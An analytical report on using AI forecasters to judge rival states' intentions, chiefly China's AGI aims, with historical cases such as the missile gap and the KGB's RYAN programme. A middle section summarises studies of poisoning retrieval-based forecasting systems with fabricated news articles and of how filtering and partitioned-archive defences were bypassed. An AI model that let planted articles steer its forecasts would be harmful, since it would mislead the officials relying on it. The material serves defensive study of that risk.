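- A post on the forum LessWrong ran under the headline *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though its author thought that such a short mention showed little understanding of AGI.
- Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called the wording hedged. It suggested that Beijing may doubt that ever-larger models are the only route to more general AI.
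- *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter, found that the plan mainly concerns putting AI to productive use, and noted that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily carry the same connotations as "AGI".
- Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published five months before the plan, makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It traces the goal from a 2017 national plan through speeches by Xi Jinping to local programmes. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and in 2023 adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson argues that China is pursuing both frontier research and wide adoption because they support each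 other.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, takes the opposite view on the same podcast, calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says Chinese leaders think AI will transform the economy and want it used in manufacturing, health care and government services. Some company founders talk about AGI, but it is mostly not their overriding goal. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who are intent on getting AI widely used at home in ways they can monitor and steer.

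Johnson is right that a state can pursue both adoption and AGI, so proof of adoption doesn't rule out a race. The argument is weaker where Johnson infers an AGI aim from central government documents that don't mention AGI. Johnson treats the government's August 2025 "AI+" policy as making applied AGI a national benchmark, but the passages Johnson quotes are about AI agents and large models, which a state would also need for an adoption programme. The local programmes are stronger evidence because they name AGI, but they show less about what the national leadership wants.

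Spending seems to support Chan's view. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of about $163 billion for each American company. However, Chan also says that American export controls limit the computing power of Chinese labs, and a company that cannot get enough chips may spend less than it wants to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the Chinese approach to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. The American controls have therefore made it harder to infer Chinese intentions from Chinese spending.

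By late 2026 the evidence had changed again. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that China's AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown. On 20 November President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the short Chinese record of their meeting adds little detail. Companies, party theorists and the national leadership may want different things, so a forecast of China's intentions has to specify which of these groups it covers.

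Experts have long disagreed in this way. Jervis argued in a 1968 article that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. On this account, Cold War scholars disagreed about deterrence because they perceived Soviet intentions differently, not because they held different general views of international relations. Snyder adds another of Jervis's findings, that people tend to overestimate how much a rival intends the harm it does and underestimate how much the rival is reacting to them.

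A machine forecaster that searches for information about China's aims will find the same commentators. If it reads ten articles about the one phrase in the Five-Year Plan, it still has only one piece of evidence. An analyst can check how much the choice of sources matters by running the system once with only Johnson's arguments and once with only Chan's. If the probability changes from 70% to 25%, the forecast depends mainly on which experts the system happened to find.

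### Three questions that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast of whether China intends to race, because no public event will settle the question. Johnson's more concrete prediction, that Beijing will set more prescriptive targets for computing power and AI capability "in the short run", has no deadline or threshold. An analyst can do better by asking separately about the parts of racing: speed, the willingness to give up some cooperation, and the aim of getting ahead.

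| Question | What "yes" would suggest | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will Alibaba announce a plan to invest at least $100 billion in AI over three years, by the end of 2027? | Chinese AI development is speeding up | Secret and state spending, and whether the money goes to research or to serving customers |
| Will China have export rules in force by 30 June 2027 that restrict AI models by size or training computation? | Beijing will give up some trade and exchange to keep advanced AI at home | Whether it wants to win a race, prevent misuse or keep control of its companies |
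| Will China's State Council publish a target date for achieving general AI, by the end of 2027? | Building AGI early has become a central government goal | Secret targets, and whether officials would act on a public one |

None of the three covers safety testing. Cutting safety tests to save time is the most worrying way for a government to race, and outsiders would rarely see it happen.

The question about export rules comes from a draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the proposed additions to China's control list. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, gives the thresholds. The draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

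- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

These thresholds target the most advanced models, which is consistent with a race. AsiaOne describes the draft as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its competition with Washington. But the draft also covers solar power and biotechnology, and it would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. The commerce ministry says it also wants to stop the spread of AI that writes malicious software.

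荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent developed by a company in China. The company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. That history suggests that the Chinese government is worried about losing control of its companies, which might be true whether or not it was in an AI race.

According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Beijing would probably say this whether or not it were true, so the statement is weak evidence of its intentions. The rules are somewhat better evidence because they burden exporters, who had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, before the public consultation closed on 15 November. But the burden is modest, since technology already in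 the public domain is exempt. Of the three Chinese models that 荣 lists above the size threshold, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have open-source versions that the rules would barely affect. The third, ERNIE 5.0, is closed and would not qualify for the exemption.

A question can be easy to score even if its answer would reveal little about intentions. Suppose an analyst thinks Beijing is equally likely to be racing or focused on industry. The export rules might have an 80% chance of coming into force if it is racing and 70% if it isn't. A "yes" would then raise the probability of a race from 50% to only 53%. A published AGI deadline might have a 20% chance if Beijing is racing and 3% if it isn't. A "yes" would raise the probability of a race to 87%, but the far more likely "no" would lower it only to 45%. A machine forecaster could therefore earn excellent Brier scores on such questions and leave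 the government nearly as unsure about Beijing's aims as before.

### Simulated leaders

Simulation seems to be a more direct way to learn how a leader thinks. With a tool like the CIA's chatbot, an analyst could ask a virtual Xi how China would respond to new chip restrictions, and why.

The virtual leader is limited to information from its builders and its training, such as speeches, biographies, past decisions and perhaps intelligence reports. It will lack the private information that Fearon describes unless spies have obtained it. A persona based mainly on speeches will reflect the image the leader wanted to project, and speeches are the easiest evidence for a state to fake.

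The dispute over China's aims would also carry over into the simulation. A persona briefed with Johnson's article might start a crash programme in 80 of 100 runs, while one briefed with Chan's remarks might do so in only 20. Running the simulation more often would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which briefing was right.

An agency could test whether a simulated leader has predictive value by asking it about the real leader's next public decisions and scoring the answers. The agency should also score a simple rule for comparison, such as assuming that the leader will do the same as last time. The CIA does not appear to have published results of this kind. Without them, a simulated leader is more useful for suggesting moves that analysts have not considered than for estimating how likely those moves are.

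China's military wants its own forecasting tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. Others were for decision-support systems, which organise information and suggest actions to commanders. Probasco and colleagues think the military may value these systems especially because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

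A purchase request is better evidence of intentions than a speech, because a buyer who misdescribes what it wants may get the wrong product. But these requests show what the military was interested in, not what it now uses. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which of them led to working systems.

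Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways of sending diplomatic and military signals if Chinese commanders come to rely on such software. The software might classify a carefully worded statement as routine news, even though an experienced diplomat would recognise it as a warning. American officials would then have to consider how the software would process a message as well as how Chinese leaders would interpret it.

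### Differences by country and language

A language model might judge the same conduct more harshly from one country than from another. *AI and the Future of Conflict*, a description of research by the Washington think-tank CSIS, includes bias and "misreading adversary intent" among the faults CSIS tests for before governments use models in planning. An agency can run a basic test itself. It writes a short account of a state that doubles its computing power, stops publishing research and shortens its safety tests, and asks the model how likely the state is to have started a crash programme. It then changes only the country's name and asks again.

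A gap between the forecasts for two countries may be justified, because a careful forecaster would account for their different histories. Outcomes can help show whether the gap is a bias. If hostile acts that the model puts at 30% happen 30% of the time for France but only 15% of the time for China, the model overestimates the chance of hostile acts by China. Detecting an error of that size would take several dozen resolved forecasts for each country, which an agency could collect for sanctions and military exercises but not for secret AI programmes.

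The agency should also ask the same question in English and in Chinese. If the facts and the meaning are the same, different answers show that at least one is wrong, because the true probability does not depend on the language. But it can be hard to keep the meaning the same. The Five-Year Plan's term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or the looser "general artificial intelligence", so an English question that says "AGI" may lead a model towards Silicon Valley's idea of a race. Similarly, jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*'s warning to mean the milder "intelligence burst".

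The language a system searches in can also affect what it finds. AsiaOne's English report on the draft export rules omits the numerical thresholds, while 荣's Chinese article includes them. A system that searched only in English might miss the details it needs to write a good question about the rules.

### What happens if we restrict chips?

A government considering new chip restrictions needs to know how likely the rival is to accelerate its AI programme if the restrictions are imposed, and how likely if they are not. An ordinary forecast of whether the rival will accelerate averages these two probabilities, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks the government is to impose the restrictions.

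Several companies, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already sell conditional forecasts. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand them. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person. This is a second-hand account of a test on older models, and the institute is preparing a new one. For now, the evidence that models match the best human forecasters does not extend to conditional questions, which policy decisions depend on.

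Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead when bad relations contribute to both the restrictions and the rival's response, as in the earlier example of the metals ban. The table uses 100 invented cases, half with high tension and half with low, to show how large the error can be.

| Tension beforehand | Government's choice | Cases | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Restricts chips | 40 | 28 (70%) |
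| High | Does not restrict | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Low | Restricts chips | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Low | Does not restrict | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The rival accelerates in 31 of the 50 cases with restrictions (62%) and in 14 of the 50 without (28%). A forecaster who reports these percentages has answered the conditional question correctly. But at either level of tension the difference is only 10 points, and the other 24 arise because most restrictions came at tense moments. An official might mistakenly attribute all 34 points to the restrictions.

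To estimate the effect of the restrictions themselves, the analyst has to give both choices the same mix of high and low tension:

P(accelerates if we restrict) = Σ P(accelerates | restrict, *t*) × P(*t*)

Here *t* is the level of tension before the decision, and Σ means adding up over its possible values. If high and low tension are equally common, the result is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50%. The same sum without restrictions gives 40%. If the government already knows that tension is high, it should compare 70% with 60% instead.

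The analyst must use the level of tension before the decision, because restrictions may increase tension, and any acceleration that results is part of their effect. The calculation also assumes that nothing except tension causes both the restrictions and the acceleration. In an AI race, a government might restrict chips because its spies report that the rival has already begun to accelerate. A forecaster without that report would blame the restrictions for an acceleration that began before them. Officials know their own reasons for acting, so they could give the report to a secure system and ask it for a forecast.

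They also need to define "accelerate". Restrictions could make a rival spend more on AI while slowing its progress, as Chan believes they have slowed Chinese labs in the near term. A forecast of spending could then show acceleration while a forecast of capabilities shows a slowdown.

Alexander's experts suggested that machines could handle many possible common causes by making a separate conditional forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team. Alexander paid $8 a run for an earlier forecast, and at that price a machine could cover them all for about $8,200. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. Many of the combinations would have no historical precedent, so the system's forecasts for those would be guesses, and more runs would not add a factor that nobody had thought to include.

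Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the real world under a different policy, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times. For example, they could block one player's access to a resource in half of the replays and count how often that player speeds up its research in each half. The difference between the two halves is the true effect of the block, which they can compare with a model's forecast.

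Alexander argues that Freeciv need not be as hard to predict as real politics. If models do much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones in the game, the gap may be similar outside it. This is plausible for errors of logic, such as confusing the effect of a restriction with the effect of tension. But Freeciv's computer players follow programmed rules and have no disagreeing ministries or voters to satisfy. A model could learn to predict their responses very well and still fail to predict whether a real government would answer chip restrictions with a crash programme.

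## Can a rival mislead the forecaster, and can a forecast change what it predicts?

A rival can easily mislead a machine forecaster, because most of these systems rely on news that almost anyone can publish. In tests, a single invented article was often enough to reverse a forecast. A forecast can also change the event it predicts once governments act on it, and whether it comes true is then a poor measure of how good it was.

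### False news

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes false stories in bulk. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test the following month in which only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported the Kremlin's claims. It argues that the earlier study relied on obscure questions and did not publish the full set.

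The second study is only mildly reassuring about secret programmes, because it found that chatbots cited Pravda sites almost exclusively on narrow subjects that reliable media had not covered. A rival's secret AI programme is such a subject, so a chatbot would find few reliable reports to cite instead of a planted story. The network also remains active, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

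Those studies tested chatbots on factual claims, whereas Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested forecasting systems. For each question, they had a language model write one realistic news article about an invented event. They rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's and xAI's, from published descriptions and let them search an archive that contained the fake article. (Stadie also helped write the report on the original Bridgewater system.) The table shows the results for political questions. A reversal means that a forecast crossed 50% to the side the fake article favoured.

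| System | Found the fake article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple forecaster, one search | 33% | 31% |
| Bridgewater design | 98% | 63% |
| xAI design | 97% | 74% |

The more thorough systems did worse because they ran more searches and so nearly always found the fake article. When Zhang and Stadie gave the fake article directly to the simple forecaster, the article reversed 88% of the political forecasts that had contradicted it. Across all the prediction-market questions, a fake article moved 52% of forecasts across the 50% line, while a genuine article in its place moved 17%, so novelty alone does not explain the effect.

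The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, so a fake was easier to find there than on the open web. But *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used a collection of 17.4 million news articles, and its forecasters still found 84% of the fake articles planted in it. One fake article flipped 56% of forecasts, though these were small, erratic models that flipped 12% of forecasts between two runs with no fake at all. Attributing the fake to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made almost no difference. In one case, the forecast probability that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin rose from 15% to 85% after fake reports of a draft directive from China's State Council, and a fake draft directive on AI would be no harder to write.

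Such fakes are hard for models to spot because the events are more recent than their training data. When Zhang and Stadie showed models one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine news. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervising agent in the Bridgewater design noted that the story had thin sourcing. But the supervisor can replace the other agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

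A government might not notice the damage in its accuracy records. On share-price questions, the simple forecaster's average accuracy was about the same with the fake articles (52%) as without them (48%). But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The two effects cancelled out because the attacker was guessing. A rival state knows its own plans, so it could point the forecaster the wrong way every time. If it did this on only five questions out of 500, the average score would barely change.

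Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences on share-price questions. The first has the model discard passages that look fake. This cut reversals from 74% to 23%, but it also threw out 34% of the genuine passages. The second divides the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each, and takes the median, so one article can affect only one forecast. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%. An attacker can get around both with little effort. Four versions of the fake story, each from a different angle, raised reversals under the divided archive to 38%. A genuine article with one altered fact got past the filter about two-thirds of the time.

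The two defences together stopped an attack that used four articles, but sixteen altered copies reversed 18% of forecasts, twice the rate with no attack. A state could easily publish sixteen articles. An intelligence agency could at least build and divide its own archive, which is impossible for a commercial service that searches the open web. Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring confirmation from independent sources, though nobody has measured how much genuine news that would discard. The loss could be serious when forecasting a secret programme, because the first true report may well come from a single leak.

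### Official statements

Independent news outlets offer little protection against a false official statement, because they may all quote it accurately. On 15 February 2022, Russia's defence ministry said that some of the troops near Ukraine were returning to base. Russia invaded nine days later. A forecaster that counted every report of the announcement as separate evidence would have become more confident of a withdrawal with each one.

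### Manipulated and insider-driven prices

Some machine forecasters rely heavily on prediction-market prices, so a rival that moves a price can move their forecasts too. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment that pushed prices up or down at random in 817 markets. The effects had faded somewhat after 60 days but were still visible, and markets with more traders were harder to move. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* argues that a single six-figure trade could shift a thinly traded market on whether a regime will fall. Any market on a rival's AI programme would probably be thinly traded too.

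False news can also move a price without anyone trading to manipulate it. In March 2026, while a false rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, the market price for him leaving office by the end of the year rose by about 15 points (Goldenberg, 2026, *Prediction Market Cheating Gets Creative*). A machine forecaster that used both the news and the price would have counted the same rumour twice.

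Someone can also tamper with the record that decides who wins a bet. In November 2025, a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, briefly showed a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on the town's capture, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the bet paid out. ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorised edit and apologised, but its statement did not mention betting. A false result like this also distorts forecast scores, because anyone who correctly expected the town to hold gets a bad Brier score.

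Unlike manipulation, insider trading usually makes a price more accurate. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that he made about $409,881 by betting on the operation. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the 28 February strike on Iran. The risk of prison evidently doesn't deter everyone, at least when a bet pays out within days.

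Cases like these encourage observers to read a sudden large bet as a leak. Walberg (2026) argues in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market* that a government could exploit this by secretly betting $3 million on its own attack to frighten a rival, which would cost far less than moving an aircraft carrier. Walberg gives no example of a government doing so.

An episode in January 2026 shows how hard such a bluff would be to detect. BeInCrypto reports that one trader bet heavily on an American strike on Iran by 14 January, and the price reached 51%. No strike came, and the trader lost about $40,000. Iran had also closed its airspace during large protests, which could explain the rise without any manipulation. Still, anyone watching the price that week could not tell this trader from the ones who were right six weeks later.

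### Varied sources and physical evidence

A forecaster that uses many kinds of evidence may be harder to fool. The Economist reports that the German armed forces' university in Munich is adding images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras to a forecasting system for the defence ministry. Aldebaran, an intelligence firm in Dubai, collects reports from a network of people, partly because disinformation has made social media less useful for prediction.

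A bet on the weather in Paris illustrates the benefit of comparing several stations. In April 2026, the reading from a temperature sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 6°C in 12 minutes, and a trader won $21,398 on a $119 bet. Goldenberg writes that the leading theory in the press is that someone used a hair dryer on the sensor. The bet depended on that sensor alone, but checking other stations in the area would have exposed the error, because none of them recorded the jump.

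Physical evidence has limits, too. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that AI can produce satellite images of military deployments that never happened, and recommends structured reports from trained people on the ground. Fake images are mainly a danger when an agency collects pictures online. Its own satellites are much harder to fool. The agency could use them to quickly disprove a false report of a giant new data centre, but not a false account of what a real one is for.

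### When several forecasters agree

Three allied governments might each ask a machine forecaster whether a rival has started a crash AI programme, and all three might get a warning. How much this agreement should increase their confidence in the warning depends on whether the systems could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has a programme. Each system gives a warning 80% of the time if the programme exists and 20% of the time if it does not.

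| How the false alarms arise | Chance of three warnings with no programme | Chance of a programme after three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 88% |
| Half come from one false story that all three systems read | 10% | 36% |
| The three systems always give the same answer | 20% | 31% |

A single warning would raise the chance to 31%. If half the false alarms share a cause, the second and third warnings together would add only five percentage points.

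Measurements suggest that different models make similar mistakes. The most quoted figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which reports an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But part of any such correlation arises because the forecasters are predicting the same uncertain events. On questions where both outcomes are equally likely, two forecasters whose answers vary independently around 50%, typically by 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models reason alike.

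Multiple-choice tests give clearer evidence of shared errors, because models that miss a question can choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. If that also holds for forecasting, agencies that each buy the best available model will get less independent confirmation than they might expect.

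An agency can reduce the problem by choosing a less similar model. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but removing it worsened the combined forecast most, because its forecasts were the least like those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable.

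Different models can still draw on the same false article, so the evidence needs to differ as well. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites research in which giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevented herding. Allies could reduce the same risk by telling one another which models and sources each warning relied on. But agencies often keep their sources secret, even from allies.

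### Forecasts that change the outcome

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely. Suppose state A's forecaster gives a 90% chance that state B will start a crash AI programme within a year. A starts its own programme to avoid falling behind. When B finds out, it starts one too, which it might never have done otherwise.

The table assumes that B's chance of starting is 10% plus 0.8 times A's forecast, because A prepares more when the forecast is higher.

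| A's forecast | B's resulting chance of starting | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts earn the same score, although one leads to a race more than four times as often as the other. The 50% forecast is the only one that exactly matches the resulting chance of a race, yet it scores worst. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when the forecast does not affect the event.

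A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a rival's spies will steal a laboratory's most advanced model this year. The government responds by tightening security, and the chance falls to 20%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.52, about twice the 0.25 for answering 50% (lower is better), even though the warning led the government to reduce the risk. But a bad forecaster could offer the same excuse for every false alarm, and nobody could check what would have happened without the warning.

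A forecast of unrest could help prevent the unrest or help cause it. Corrado Scognamillo, the UN crisis analyst, told The Economist that such predictions, right or wrong, will tempt some governments to crack down early. The forecast then looks like a false alarm if the crackdown prevents protests, or correct if it provokes them, as the torture of teenagers did in Dara'a. Forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people, so the UN's migration agency published a forecast of displacement in Somalia with less geographical detail than it had.

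The effects of a public forecast may be especially hard to control. Walberg argues that once the media report a high market price for war, a leader who backs down may look weak, even if the price was manipulated. This is plausible, but Walberg does not measure the effect. A private forecast avoids the publicity, though the rival can still see what the government does in response.

An agency could get a fairer accuracy score by sealing a random share of its forecasts until the outcomes were known and scoring only those. Officials could not act on the sealed forecasts, so the forecasts could not change the events. But officials would also miss some real warnings. Few governments would accept that for a possible attack or a rival's crash programme, so most of the sealed forecasts would concern minor events.

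## What has happened when governments misread a rival?

Governments have built weapons, put aircraft on alert and prepared to board a ship because of false beliefs about a rival. In the late 1950s American analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer to help search for signs of a surprise attack that the West was not planning. In spring 2026 a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo reached American forces as finished intelligence. How long each error lasted depended largely on whether anyone could check it against physical evidence.

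### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies now knew that the Soviets could build such missiles, but not how many they were building. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

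The agencies' joint estimates fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 1960 | Could reach 100 |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | Could reach 500 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 on launchers |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | The present | 10–25 launchers |

About four launchers were operational in 1961. Even the June 1961 estimate, which was of the current number and not a forecast, was at least 12 times too high.

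The analysts' 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it went as fast as possible, and they may have been roughly right. Much of the American public debate treated them as estimates of what the Soviet Union intended to build. But its first ICBM was enormous and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. As in Fearon's account of war, he had private information and a reason to misrepresent it, since a state with few missiles gains from appearing to have many.

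American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But they had covered only a fraction of the country, and Air Force intelligence officers argued that the missiles could be in the rest. The argument was self-serving, because the Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, but it had some merit. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance of a large hidden force. Finding nothing would lower that estimate to 9% if the flights had a 90% chance of photographing part of such a force, but only to 44% if they had a 20% chance.

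The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. In August the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By the following summer, satellites had photographed most of the places where analysts expected to find missile bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the Soviet missile force was small. U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers in September 1961, about three years after they had warned of 500 missiles.

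By then the United States had sped up its own programmes. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of the U-2 pictures, but would not make them public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In March 1961 he asked Congress to pay for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19, and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minutemen.

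It is harder to say how much of that build-up the false estimates caused. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the United States had prepared for the worst plausible case, and would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets intended to build. But in February 1961, a month before Kennedy asked for more missiles, McNamara had already told reporters that there was no gap. The build-up also continued after September 1961. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the final numbers in large part to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. Belief in the missile gap probably made it easier to start a large build-up, which was then hard to stop because of political commitments.

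The correction had consequences too. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev had put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think that one aim was to make up for the shortage of ICBMs that Gilpatric had exposed. (Whether better information generally slows a race is a separate question, which theorists have studied with formal models.)

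This case is the closest of the three to an AI race, because the United States had to decide how fast to build while its rival hid its real progress and claimed more. People made the estimates, so the case doesn't show how reliable automated forecasts are. But an automated forecaster limited to public sources in 1959 would have found Sputnik, Khrushchev's boasts and alarming newspaper columns based on leaks. The U-2 photographs, which gave less cause for alarm, were secret.

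### RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and that they must watch for a surprise attack. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders had some grounds for worry. The United States was expanding its forces and planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could hit their command centres within minutes.

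RYAN drew on a computer model. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the president on intelligence. The government released most of it in 2015. According to the board, the KGB had the model working by 1979, with some 40,000 weighted inputs on military, economic and political strength. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

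| Soviet power as a share of American power | How the KGB interpreted it |
|---|---|
| 70% | A comfortable margin |
| 60% | Safe |
| 45% | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40% | Critical threshold |

Below 40%, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board also repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within weeks. This appears to come from an informant rather than from Soviet orders, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the model existed.

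The index measured relative strength, but the KGB used it to judge the danger of an attack. If Soviet power started at 60% of American power and stayed constant, the index would fall to 45% if American power grew by a third, and to 40% if it grew by half. The United States could therefore push the index to the critical threshold by growing richer and buying more weapons, even if no one was planning an attack. An index of a rival's computing power would have the same flaw if officials read it as a measure of hostility. The weights were also guesses. The KGB based them largely on what had mattered in the Second World War, and had no examples of surprise nuclear attacks to test them against.

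The model needed data, and KGB officers abroad also had to look for signs of an attack. Christopher Andrew, a historian, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, published many of the orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). In February 1983 headquarters told the London office to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, find out where officials and their families would shelter, and watch for contacts with church leaders and bankers. It also told officers to look for a rise in blood donations and in the price paid for blood, apparently unaware that British donors are not paid.

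According to Gordievsky, many officers in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway, because headquarters had asked for them and an officer who found nothing might seem lazy. Headquarters then treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more, so the number of reports grew even though nothing in London had changed.

A long enough list of warning signs will produce false alarms by chance. A later version of the RYAN catalogue, preserved in East German files, had nearly 300 signs. If each independently had a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about three would appear in an average month, and at least one in 95% of months. To learn anything from the signs, the KGB needed to know how many usually appeared in peacetime, but it had started collecting them only after it became afraid.

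The dispute about RYAN concerns Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the steps leading to a nuclear strike. Tension was already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. Gordievsky reported that, during the exercise, KGB headquarters wrongly told its offices abroad that American bases had gone on alert, and asked them for more information.

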